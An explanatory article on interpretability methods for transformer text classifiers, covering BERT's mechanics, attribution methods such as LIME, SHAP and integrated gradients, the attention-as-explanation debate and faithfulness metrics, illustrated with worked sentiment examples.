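# Explaining the Decisions and Errors of Transformer Text Classifiers, and What Linguistic Knowledge Adds

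## What does a transformer text classifier do, and what would count as explaining it?

Text classification means giving a text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, hateful or acceptable for a post, or a topic for a news story. Many current classifiers are transformers, a family of neural networks that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer text classifier takes in a text and returns a label with a probability, but no reason for the label. Some researchers try to supply the reason after training, and others collect the classifier's errors and look for patterns in them. Both groups can draw on the much older grammars, word lists and rules that describe language. How much these help anyone understand a transformer's decisions, and how much using them reduces accuracy, are empirical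 questions.

### From a sentence to a label

A human reader immediately labels the sentence "the casting was not bad but the movie was horrible" as negative. The classic model for this task is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues presented in *BERT* (2018). It is an encoder, meaning a transformer that turns a text into vectors and can use the context on both sides of every word.

BERT first splits the text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word fragments. The ten words here are common enough to stay whole, but BERT would split a rare word into pieces. The software adds a classification token, CLS for short, at the front and a separator at the end, which makes twelve tokens. Each token then becomes a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position and one for the segment of the input it belongs to. The position vector matters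 because word order can change the verdict. Swapping the two descriptions gives "the casting was horrible but the movie was not bad", which uses the same ten words but is mildly favourable to the film. Without position vectors, the network would give both sentences identical probabilities, because attention, the operation that comes next, ignores word order.

The twelve vectors pass through twelve layers. In each layer the network computes three new vectors from every token's current one: a query, a key and a value. Stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, they enter the formula of Vaswani and colleagues:

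$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

For the token "bad", the network takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token in the sentence and divides each result by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in each key. Softmax then turns these scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The output for "bad" is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, so a large weight on "not" lets the negation alter the vector for "bad". Each layer runs twelve such operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately, and the next layer repeats the procedure.

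After the last layer, the classifier uses only the vector at the CLS position, $C$, to choose a label. A linear layer $W$ has one row of 768 numbers per label, and the dot product of each row with $C$ is that label's score. The classifier then outputs the probabilities $\text{softmax}(CW^{\top})$. If the scores are 2 for negative and −1 for positive, the probabilities are about 0.95 and 0.05.

The network's weights are set in two rounds of training. In pre-training, Devlin and colleagues hid parts of a 3.3-billion-word collection of books and Wikipedia text and trained the network to restore them. They also trained it to tell whether one passage followed another. In fine-tuning, they added the linear layer, which has only 1,536 weights when there are two labels, and adjusted the whole network on labelled examples. The CLS vector is not a useful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning. The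 smaller BERT reached 93.5% accuracy on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative that is often used in this literature.

BERT is now a historical model, but its design is still used. *UltraBERT* describes a recent revival of encoders using techniques from large language models. The sentiment classifier in *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (2026) puts the same linear layer and softmax on top of ModernBERT, one of these newer encoders.

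A large language model can do the same job from a prompt, with no change to its parameters. The user writes an instruction, the permitted labels and the sentence, perhaps with a few solved examples. The model is a decoder, so each token attends only to the tokens before it, and the output is a probability for every possible next token. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) sets the task as a multiple-choice question and picks the answer token with the highest probability. Labels such as "very negative" span several tokens, and *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) compares several rules for scoring them. The simplest adds up the log-probabilities of a label's tokens, $s(y)=\sum_i \log p(t_i \mid x, t_{<i})$, and applies softmax across the labels. Confidence computed from token probabilities was more reliable than confidence the model stated in words or confidence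 estimated from repeated answers. Over eleven open models and five datasets, it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 74 to 77% of the time, against 57 to 66% for the other two methods. A prompted model may also write out reasoning before the label, which *TextReasoningBench* (2026) represents as an extra sequence $z$ generated before the answer $y$. This reasoning reads like an explanation, but it does not necessarily show how the model chose the label.

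Fine-tuned encoders and prompted language models are both still used as classifiers. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) reports an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 94.4 on SST-2 for both fine-tuned BERT and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with examples in the prompt, and 90.5 for GPT-4o. On IMDB, a set of full-length film reviews, both language models beat the best encoder by between one and two points. A million SST-2 requests cost about $8 with BERT and $600 with Claude when its prompt included examples. Newer models have replaced both language models, so these figures will soon be out of date. The difference in access may matter more for explanation. Whoever runs a fine-tuned encoder has its weights and class probabilities, whereas a company's interface to a language model often returns little besides the answer, and many explanation methods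 need more than that.

### Why the weights are not an explanation

Someone with a copy of BERT has every number that went into the decision. The model has 110 million parameters, and it computes another 20,736 attention weights for the example's twelve tokens (twelve layers, twelve heads, twelve tokens by twelve). The 768 coordinates of each token's vector have no labelled meanings. The same parameters process every other sentence, so a list of them cannot show what determined the decision on this one. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) put "simply print all weights" at the lowest possible level of abstraction. Citing Tim Miller's review of social-science research on explanation, they say that a useful explanation selects one or two causes out of very many.

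Attention weights don't show whether the label depended on particular words, although they look like a better candidate for an explanation because each belongs to a pair of words, and Vaswani and colleagues remarked that many heads seemed to behave in ways related to sentence structure. A large weight between "movie" and "horrible" in the fifth layer, for example, shows only that information could pass between those positions.

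An explanation therefore has to leave out nearly everything, and what it should keep depends on what the person wants to know. A *local* explanation concerns one decision, such as why the model labelled this sentence negative. Its most common form is an attribution, which scores each word or token by how much it contributed to the predicted label. "Horrible" would get a high score, and "not" perhaps a slightly opposing one. A *global* explanation concerns the model as a whole, such as its general tendency to follow the clause after "but". Madsen and colleagues add an intermediate kind, which summarises what the model associates with a single label. One can check a local explanation by altering the sentence and seeing how the probability changes. Highlighting words in single reviews, however many, would not establish the global claim about "but", which has to be tested on a large sample of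 sentences containing the word.

Explanations also differ in when they arise. A post-hoc explanation is produced after training and doesn't change the model, so it doesn't reduce accuracy, but it isn't guaranteed to be true. The alternative is to build a model that a person can read directly. Suppose a program scores "bad" as −1 and "horrible" as −2 and adds up the scores. Anyone can follow it, and its score of −3 gives the example the correct label, but it also gives −3 to the version with the descriptions exchanged. Such methods generally share this weakness. *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification* (Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer, 2018) reports that simple word-list and bag-of-words classifiers do well overall but are not equipped to handle contrast and negation.

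Most models proposed as readable are less transparent than a word counter, and their readability needs checking. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. Their example is attention, which several papers had treated as readable before others cast doubt on it. Often only one stage of a model is readable. Madsen and colleagues mention networks that answer a question by first composing a small readable program, but how the network arrives at that program can remain obscure. Prompted models further complicate the division between readable models and post-hoc explanation. In *Towards Transparent AI*, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) classify the reasoning that such a model writes before its answer as "prompt-time" explanation, separate from the post-hoc kind.

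### Faithful, plausible, transparent, robust

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually relied on. *Plausibility* is the degree to which it looks reasonable to a person. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Suppose that reviewers in the training data happened to mention casting mostly when they were complaining. The classifier may then label the example negative largely because of the word "casting". The word would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a valid reason for it. Suppose also that a second network, trained on explanations that people wrote, outputs "The reviewer calls the movie horrible." Readers would accept this explanation, but it would be wrong about what the classifier relied on. Replacing "horrible" with "wonderful" would expose the error if the label stayed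 negative, whereas surveying readers would not expose it.

Jacovi and Goldberg make this a rule. They argue that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who could judge it would already understand the model. They extend the warning to usefulness with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the sensible-looking highlights mark the correct answers, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the classifier works. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly treats utility, or how much an explanation helps someone towards a goal, as a separate quality.

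An explanation can be useful without being perfectly faithful. Any explanation short enough to read is an approximation and will fail on some inputs, so Jacovi and Goldberg want a graded measure of whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs. With language models, the risk is probably that explanations will be plausible but unfaithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human feedback works against faithful self-explanation because it rewards answers people like. This is a conjecture about the cause, and separate experiments are needed to measure the gap between plausibility and faithfulness.

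*Transparency* is the degree to which a person can correctly tell what information decided a prediction. Many writers use the word for any openness about a model, but this stricter sense is worth keeping because it requires an explanation to be both faithful and easy to understand. A printout of all the weights is not transparent in this sense, because it is completely faithful but doesn't help a reader understand the prediction. Neither is the sentence about the horrible movie, which is easy to understand but gives the reader a false belief.

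*Robustness* is how well a classifier maintains its performance on texts that differ from the training data or that someone has deliberately altered. A robust classifier should still answer "negative" when "horrible" is misspelled as "horible", or when the review is about a hotel. A classifier that relies on the word "casting" would lose that clue in a hotel review. Robustness also requires the answer to change when it should, as when the two descriptions are exchanged.

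### What linguistic knowledge offers

Linguistic knowledge means explicit descriptions of language made by people. The simplest are parts of speech. In the example, "casting" is a noun, "bad" and "horrible" are adjectives, and "but" is a conjunction. A parse tree shows which words belong together or depend on each other. The example's tree would join two clauses at "but", attach "not" to "bad", and connect "horrible" with "movie" rather than "casting", which distinguishes the sentence from its rearranged version. A sentiment lexicon is a list of words with scores for how favourable they are, like the one in the counting program. Researchers also design features by hand, such as the number of negations in a text.

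Discourse rules describe how clauses relate. The one that recurs in work on sentiment is "A but B": the sentiment of the whole sentence follows that of the part after "but". Krishna and colleagues write it as a degree of agreement between 0 and 1. If $p_\theta(y \mid B)$ is the probability the classifier gives to label $y$ when it receives only clause B, then

$$r_\theta(x,y)=p_\theta(y \mid B)$$

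for a sentence $x$ of this form, and $r_\theta(x,y)=1$ for any other sentence. A classifier that gives "the movie was horrible" a 0.97 probability of being negative thus satisfies the rule to degree 0.97 by labelling the full example negative.

The rule applies only to sentences of the form "A but B", which Krishna and colleagues found to be 11.5% of the SST-2 test sentences. It also needs a separate way to judge the sentiment of B. *Feature Extraction Functions for Neural Logic Rule Learning* (2020) gives the example "you can taste it, but there 's no fizz", where the rule picks out the second clause but a word list would find little there to score. The rule also describes only a tendency. *Learning from Noisy Crowd Labels with Logics* (2023) states that the sentiment after "but" "generally dominates". When Krishna and colleagues had nine people rate "flat, but with a revelatory performance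 by michelle williams" from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), the average was 0.56, close to neutral, although the second clause alone is full of praise.

Linguistic knowledge can be used in three ways. It can describe errors. Madsen and colleagues illustrate a review that a classifier gets wrong with "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", and someone could describe the error as "fails on contrasts between two adjectives" and check that description against further cases. Linguistic knowledge can also help test the model, either through sentences built to differ in one grammatical respect or through a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors to see whether they contain information such as parts of speech. Finally, it can be built into the model as extra features, trees or rules that contribute to the decision.

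People hope that this last use, giving a classifier readable linguistic parts, will make it more transparent without making it less robust. But a hybrid model, which combines a transformer's vectors with explicit features, trees or rules, may receive a correct parse tree and not use it, in which case showing the tree misleads readers. A readable rule can also fail. For example, a rule that assumes "but" joins contrasting clauses would misread "the critics had nothing but praise". Researchers therefore need to test whether people correctly identify the information behind a decision more often with the linguistic parts than without them, and whether the classifier stays accurate on unfamiliar and altered text.

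## How do post-hoc methods assign credit to words?

Most attribution methods compare the classifier's output on a text with its output on altered versions of that text, and turn the differences into a score for each word. The scores depend heavily on which versions the method uses. The two-word review "not bad" is short enough to show this in full. Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities of a positive label:

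| Words the classifier receives | P(positive) |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "bad" | 0.1 |
| "not bad" | 0.6 |

Let $v(S)$ be the probability of a positive label when the classifier receives only the words in the set $S$. Each of the two words alone lowers this probability relative to an empty text, but together they raise it. An attribution has to reduce this pattern to two numbers, one per word, and there is more than one reasonable way to do that.

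### Deleting one word at a time

The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability falls. If $N$ is the full set of words, the score of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = v(N) - v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

Deleting "not" from "not bad" lowers the model's output from 0.6 to 0.1, so "not" scores 0.6 − 0.1 = +0.5. Deleting "bad" instead lowers the output to 0.4, so "bad" scores 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. A text of $n$ words needs $n+1$ calls to the model, one for the full text and one for each deletion, so "the casting was not bad but the movie was horrible" needs 11.

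Each score correctly predicts the effect of deleting one word, but the scores don't add up to the effect of the whole text. They sum to 0.7, although the probability for the full text is only 0.1 higher than for the empty text. Leave-one-out can also miss words that duplicate each other. If a review calls a film both "horrible" and "dreadful", deleting either word alone may hardly change the probability, so both may score near zero.

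Like every method that removes words, deletion also produces odd texts. "The casting was not but the movie was horrible" is ungrammatical, and the classifier may react to the broken grammar as well as to the missing word. One can instead replace the word with a mask token, as in BERT's pre-training, but Madsen and colleagues point out that this works only if the model accepts masked text as valid input, which some models don't.

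### LIME: fitting a simple model around one text

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed removing many words at once and fitting a simple model to the results. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), works as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the text by keeping a random selection of its words. A vector $z'$ of ones and zeros records which words each copy $z$ contains.
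2. Run the classifier $f$ on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance $D$ from the original text $x$, $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. For text, $D$ is the cosine distance.
4. Fit a linear model $g$ with at most $K$ non-zero coefficients by minimising $\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-g(z'))^2$. The coefficients are the word scores.

"Not bad" has only four versions, so sampling is unnecessary. Suppose the weights are 1 for the full text, 0.5 for each single word and 0.1 for the empty text. The best-fitting linear model then has an intercept of 0.10 and scores of +0.38 for "not" and +0.08 for "bad". With equal weights on all four versions, the scores become +0.2 and −0.1. The user chooses the kernel width $\sigma$, which controls how fast the weights shrink. This setting, which few readers of an explanation see, can therefore determine whether "bad" counts for or against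 the label.

LIME needs one model call per copy. In a test by Ribeiro and colleagues, it took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees using 5,000 copies. At the prices Valdes Gonzalez reported, 5,000 requests would cost about four cents with BERT and $3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. LIME doesn't need access to the model's weights and can work from predicted labels alone, so it can explain a language model behind a company's interface. But the random copies differ from run to run, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting the linear model adds uncertainty that users should not overlook.

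LIME can reveal when a classifier relies on shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from those about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

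### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. For a classifier, the players are the words and the payoff is the change in probability from the empty text to the full one. If we reveal the words to the classifier one at a time, each in its original position, a word's contribution is the change in probability when we reveal it. Its Shapley value is the average of that contribution over all possible orders.

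| Order of revealing | Change from "not" | Change from "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 |
| "bad", then "not" | 0.6 − 0.1 = +0.5 | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 |
| Average | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The two values sum to 0.1, which is exactly the difference between 0.6 and 0.5. For $n$ words, one can group the orders by the set $S$ of words that come before word $i$:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

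"Bad" therefore scores +0.2 under leave-one-out and −0.1 under Shapley for the same classifier. Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. Leave-one-out measures the effect of deleting "bad" from the text, so it is the method to use for predicting that edit, which would lower the probability by 0.2. The Shapley value divides the rise of 0.1 over the empty text among the words, and half of its evidence about "bad" comes from a case where "not" is absent.

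Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley values into wide use under the name SHAP. They observed that LIME and several other methods explain a prediction with a sum of the same form, $g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i z'_i$. They proved that, for any fixed definition of removing a word, only Shapley values meet all three of the following conditions. The scores must add up to the model's output; an absent feature must score zero; and if a model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, its score must not fall. LIME's usual settings break the first condition, the third or both. In the equal-weight fit above, for instance, the linear model gives "not bad" a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.6.

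The difficulty is the cost. Exact values need the classifier's output on all $2^n$ subsets of the words, which is 1,024 calls for the ten-word sentence and over a million for twenty words. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation, runs the classifier on a sample of the subsets and fits a linear model as LIME does, but with the weights

$$\pi(z')=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(n-|z'|)}$$

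where $|z'|$ is the number of words kept. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full text, which forces the linear model to match both exactly. In the example this fixes $\phi_0$ at 0.5 and the sum of the two scores at 0.1, and the best fit to the remaining two texts gives +0.2 and −0.1 again. With all subsets the result is exact. With a sample it is an estimate, and its cost is one call for each subset in the sample.

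The uniqueness of Shapley values doesn't settle what $v(S)$ should be when words are missing. One option is to fill every gap with a fixed filler, such as a mask token. Another is to average over words that would plausibly fit the gap, so that the classifier receives "very bad" or "really bad" when "not" is missing. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain that filling gaps without regard to the remaining words generally gives the same result as filling them to suit those words only when the features are independent, which words in a sentence never are. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the context-dependent average but simplified the calculation by assuming independence, so a reader of a SHAP plot needs to know how the software filled the gaps.

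### Gradients and integrated gradients

Someone who has the model's weights can avoid deleting words altogether. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one nudges an input number. The inputs here are the coordinates of the token vectors. Gradient times input multiplies each coordinate by its gradient and adds up the products for each token:

$$\phi_i=\sum_j x_{ij}\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

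Here $F$ is the output for the chosen label and $x_{ij}$ is coordinate $j$ of token $i$. The calculation takes one forward pass (an ordinary prediction) and one backward pass to obtain the gradients.

Scoring words by their gradients can fail where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although it is the only input and moved the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, when a classifier puts the probability that a review is negative close to 1, the words that raised the probability may have tiny gradients.

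Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline $x'$, which stands for the absence of any signal, to the actual input $x$. For one coordinate the score is

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

and a token's score is the sum over its coordinates. In the levelled-off example the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in output. This property, completeness, holds in general. By the chain rule, the rate at which $F$ changes along the path is $\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,\partial F/\partial x_i$. Integrating that rate from start to finish gives $F(x)-F(x')$, and integrating it term by term gives the sum of the scores.

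Software approximates the integral with a sum over small steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of the integral, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass. For text, they recommend a baseline in which every token vector is all zeros. No sequence of words corresponds to this baseline, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector represents a word with no importance. When they applied the method to a classifier that predicts what type of answer a question calls for, "how many" scored high for numeric answers, as expected, but the name "charles" triggered yes/no answers.

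The four probabilities for "not bad" don't determine what happens between them, but one can connect them smoothly with

$$F(a,b)=0.5-0.1a-0.4b+0.6ab$$

where $a$ fades in "not" and $b$ fades in "bad", each from 0 to 1. At the full text the gradients are −0.1 + 0.6 = +0.5 and −0.4 + 0.6 = +0.2, the same as leave-one-out. Averaged along the path from the empty text, they are −0.1 + 0.3 = +0.2 and −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1, the same as Shapley. A real transformer need not behave so neatly, and on other functions integrated gradients and Shapley values differ.

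The choice of baseline can change the result as much as the choice of method. If the path starts from "not" instead of the empty text, integrated gradients assigns +0.2 to "bad" and zero to "not". Sarpong and Commey use a similar two-variable example to show that each set of scores is valid relative to its own baseline. They also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

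| Method | "not" | "bad" | Cost for a text of $n$ words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | +0.5 | +0.2 | $n+1$ calls |
| LIME, with the unequal weights above | +0.38 | +0.08 | one call per altered copy, often thousands |
| Shapley values, exact | +0.2 | −0.1 | $2^n$ calls |
| Kernel SHAP | +0.2 | −0.1 | one call per sampled subset |
| Gradient times input | +0.5 | +0.2 | one forward and one backward pass |
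| Integrated gradients, empty baseline | +0.2 | −0.1 | usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
| Attention weights | not determined by the four probabilities | not determined by the four probabilities | one forward pass |

### What a score for each word leaves out

The disagreement over "bad" comes from the way the two words interact. On its own, "not" changes the probability by −0.1 and "bad" changes it by −0.4. If the effects simply added up, "not bad" would have a probability of zero. It has 0.6, so the combination contributes

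$$v(\text{not bad})-v(\text{not})-v(\text{bad})+v(\varnothing)=0.6-0.4-0.1+0.5=+0.6$$

Shapley values split this 0.6 equally between the words, which gives "not" −0.1 + 0.3 = +0.2 and "bad" −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1. Leave-one-out credits the full 0.6 to each word, so it is counted twice and the scores add up to 0.7. With either method, the reader sees two numbers and cannot tell from them that "not" reverses "bad". A reader who sees +0.2 beside "not" might reasonably conclude that the classifier treats it as a favourable word, when on its own it lowers the probability.

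Interaction scores report the joint effect separately. The Shapley–Taylor index, which Sarpong and Commey describe, extends Shapley values to groups of words. For "not bad" it gives −0.1 to "not", −0.4 to "bad" and +0.6 to the pair, which still sum to 0.1. Integrated Hessians also scores pairs, using second derivatives, which measure how the gradient for one word changes as another word fades in. On the smooth function above, it assigns only 0.3 to the pair and the rest of the interaction to the single words, so interaction scores also depend on how each method defines them. They are also harder to read than single-word scores, because a ten-word sentence has 45 pairs and 120 triples.

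Another response is to score whole phrases. As a unit, "not bad" scores 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1, which readers understand at once. The difficulty is choosing the phrases. Madsen and colleagues note that Kernel SHAP can treat several tokens as one feature, which also reduces computation. They add that Partition SHAP, a variant in the SHAP software, is said to cut the number of calls from $2^M$ to $M^2$ for $M$ features.

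A parse tree provides a grammatical basis for choosing which groups of words to test. The ten-word example has 55 unbroken stretches of words, many of them meaningless, such as "bad but the". A binary parse tree has only 19 nodes, counting the single words, and they include "not bad", "the casting was not bad" and "the movie was horrible". LS-Tree, which Jianbo Chen and Michael Jordan published in 2019, runs the classifier on the words under each node, then fits word scores so that their sum at each node is as close as possible to the classifier's result. Where the parts of a phrase don't add up to the result for the whole, as in "not bad", the words interact. The number of classifier calls grows in proportion to sentence length, not exponentially.

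The tree comes from a parser, though, not from the classifier. The tree determines which phrases get a score, but the classifier may well combine words across the tree's branches. Whether such scores can show that a classifier follows a rule of grammar is a separate question.

Word order is even harder to explain. Exchanging the two descriptions in the ten-word example should change the label but leaves the set of words the same, so an explanation based only on which words are present cannot account for the change. LIME's original form for text also merges repeated words. It has one switch for both occurrences of "the" and one for both occurrences of "was", making eight switches for the ten words. To learn what order contributes, one has to reorder the words and rerun the classifier.

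### Edited texts and training examples

A *counterfactual edit* is a small change to the text that changes both the classifier's label and the gold label (the one treated as correct), such as replacing "horrible" with "wonderful". If the classifier's label changes when the gold label should stay the same, the edit has exposed an error, and researchers call the new text an adversarial example. Because an edit can change several words together, it can handle negation in a way that single-word scores cannot.

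Madsen and colleagues describe two systems that generate such edits. MiCE masks the words with the largest gradients, uses a second language model to fill the gaps with text that fits the opposite label, and repeats this until the classifier's label flips. Polyjuice generates edits without using the classifier, then keeps those that change its output most, so Madsen and colleagues question how far Polyjuice's results reflect the classifier. The number of calls depends on how many candidates the search tries.

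One can also explain a decision by the training examples that led to it. *Influence functions* estimate how much the loss $\mathcal{L}$, a measure of error, would change on the text $x$ if one training example $\tilde{x}$ had been missing:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(x)^{\top}H_\theta^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\tilde{x})$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $H_\theta$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A large positive value means that removing $\tilde{x}$ would increase the error, so the example helped. If a classifier had learned to treat "casting" as a complaint, the most influential examples might be negative reviews that mention casting. These would show where the shortcut came from, which a high score for "casting" would not.

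For each text explained, the part of the calculation that involves $H_\theta$ takes about as much computation as one pass through the training data, and the method also needs a gradient for each training example. TracIn, a simpler alternative, doesn't use second derivatives. It adds up how closely the gradients for the two examples align in each copy of the model saved during training. Both methods require the training data, which users of commercial language models rarely have.

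### Is attention an explanation?

Attention weights require no extra computation, because the network already computes them to make its prediction. By 2019 many papers highlighted words according to their attention weights and treated the brightest words as the reasons for the label. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this assumption in *Attention is not Explanation*. Most of their experiments used BiLSTMs (older networks that read a text word by word in both directions) with a single attention layer, which determined how much each word's vector counted in the final decision.

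"Attention is not Explanation" argued that, if attention explains predictions, its weights should agree with other measures of importance. The paper compared word rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. On SST film-review sentences, attention correlated at about 0.4 with gradients and 0.34 with leave-one-out. On messages about baseball and hockey, both correlations were around 0.1. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

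They also expected different attention weights to produce different predictions. To test this, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times while keeping the rest of the network fixed, and the output often barely changed. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", but the probability of a positive label stayed at 0.01. Identifying diabetes from hospital notes was an exception. A few words strongly signalled the diagnosis, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

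Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the substitute weights. A network learns its attention weights together with its other layers, but Jain and Wallace had inserted weights that no trained model had produced, with a separate set for every text. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and a two-label classifier reduces them to one number, so many weightings unsurprisingly give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be a valid explanation without being the only one.

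Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed stricter tests. When they forced the network to give every word equal weight, its F1 score on two news datasets fell by less than 0.01. They set those datasets aside, since a model that doesn't need attention can't be used to test whether attention explains anything. Next, they trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with attention as different as possible, and found that the weights could not move as far from the originals as Jain and Wallace's had. Finally, they gave the weights to a small network that scores each word without seeing its neighbours. On IMDB, this network reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from the imitating models. On a task about types of anaemia, however, the imitating models' weights did just as well as the originals.

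The two papers support different claims. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that attention weights usually carry real information about which words matter for a task. Their result doesn't establish that a particular decision depended on the words with the largest weights, though readers of highlighted text will assume it did. Jain and Wallace's experiments still count against that assumption, but Jain and Wallace conceded that gradients are not a gold standard and that their conclusions might not extend beyond the networks they tested.

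Attention weights are harder to interpret in transformers. BERT has 144 sets of them. After the first layer, the vector at "bad" may already contain information from "not", so a large weight on that position may reflect both words. The weights are never negative, so they cannot separate evidence for a label from evidence against it. Other parts of the network also matter. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) cites work that credits the feed-forward layers instead of attention, but notes that researchers in biomedicine still find attention displays relevant.

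Attention rollout combines attention weights across layers into one score per token by tracing them from the CLS token back to the input. In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) found that on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, rollout often favoured punctuation and the CLS token itself over words of praise or blame. Integrated gradients picked out the expected words more consistently, and Kernel SHAP varied between runs. But Kancharla judged the results by eye, which tests plausibility, not faithfulness. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports better evidence from an earlier experiment by Serrano and Smith, who removed words in order of importance and watched for the label to change. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient ranked the words better than using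 the weight alone.

The dispute continues. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both sides rely mainly on experiments. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested, and notes that earlier studies mostly tested encoder classifiers, not language models that generate text. Presenting attention weights as the reason for a label requires separate evidence that changing the weights, or the words they highlight, would have changed the label.

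## Do explanations report what the classifier relied on?

The most direct way to check a set of word scores is to remove the highest-scoring words and run the classifier again. If the classifier relied on those words, the probability of its label should fall. Another check is to keep only those words and see whether the classifier still produces the same label. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turned these two checks into measures that became standard for text.

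### Removing the highlighted words, or everything else

Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that a classifier gives to its predicted label $j$ for the text $x$. If $r$ is the set of highlighted words and $x\setminus r$ is the text without them, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j$$

Suppose a classifier gives "the casting was not bad but the movie was horrible" a 0.92 probability of being negative, and an attribution ranks "but" and "horrible" highest. Removing those two words leaves "the casting was not bad the movie was", and the probability falls to 0.40. With only "but horrible", it is 0.88. Comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.40 = 0.52, and sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency, so this one does well on both.

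The two measures can disagree. If a text contains both "horrible" and "dreadful" and an attribution highlights only "horrible", that word may be enough for a negative label, which makes sufficiency close to zero, a good score. But comprehensiveness will also be close to zero, a poor score, because "dreadful" keeps the label negative when "horrible" is removed. The scores also depend on how many words are highlighted. An explanation that highlights the whole text has a perfect sufficiency of zero. DeYoung and colleagues therefore removed or kept the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens and averaged the results.

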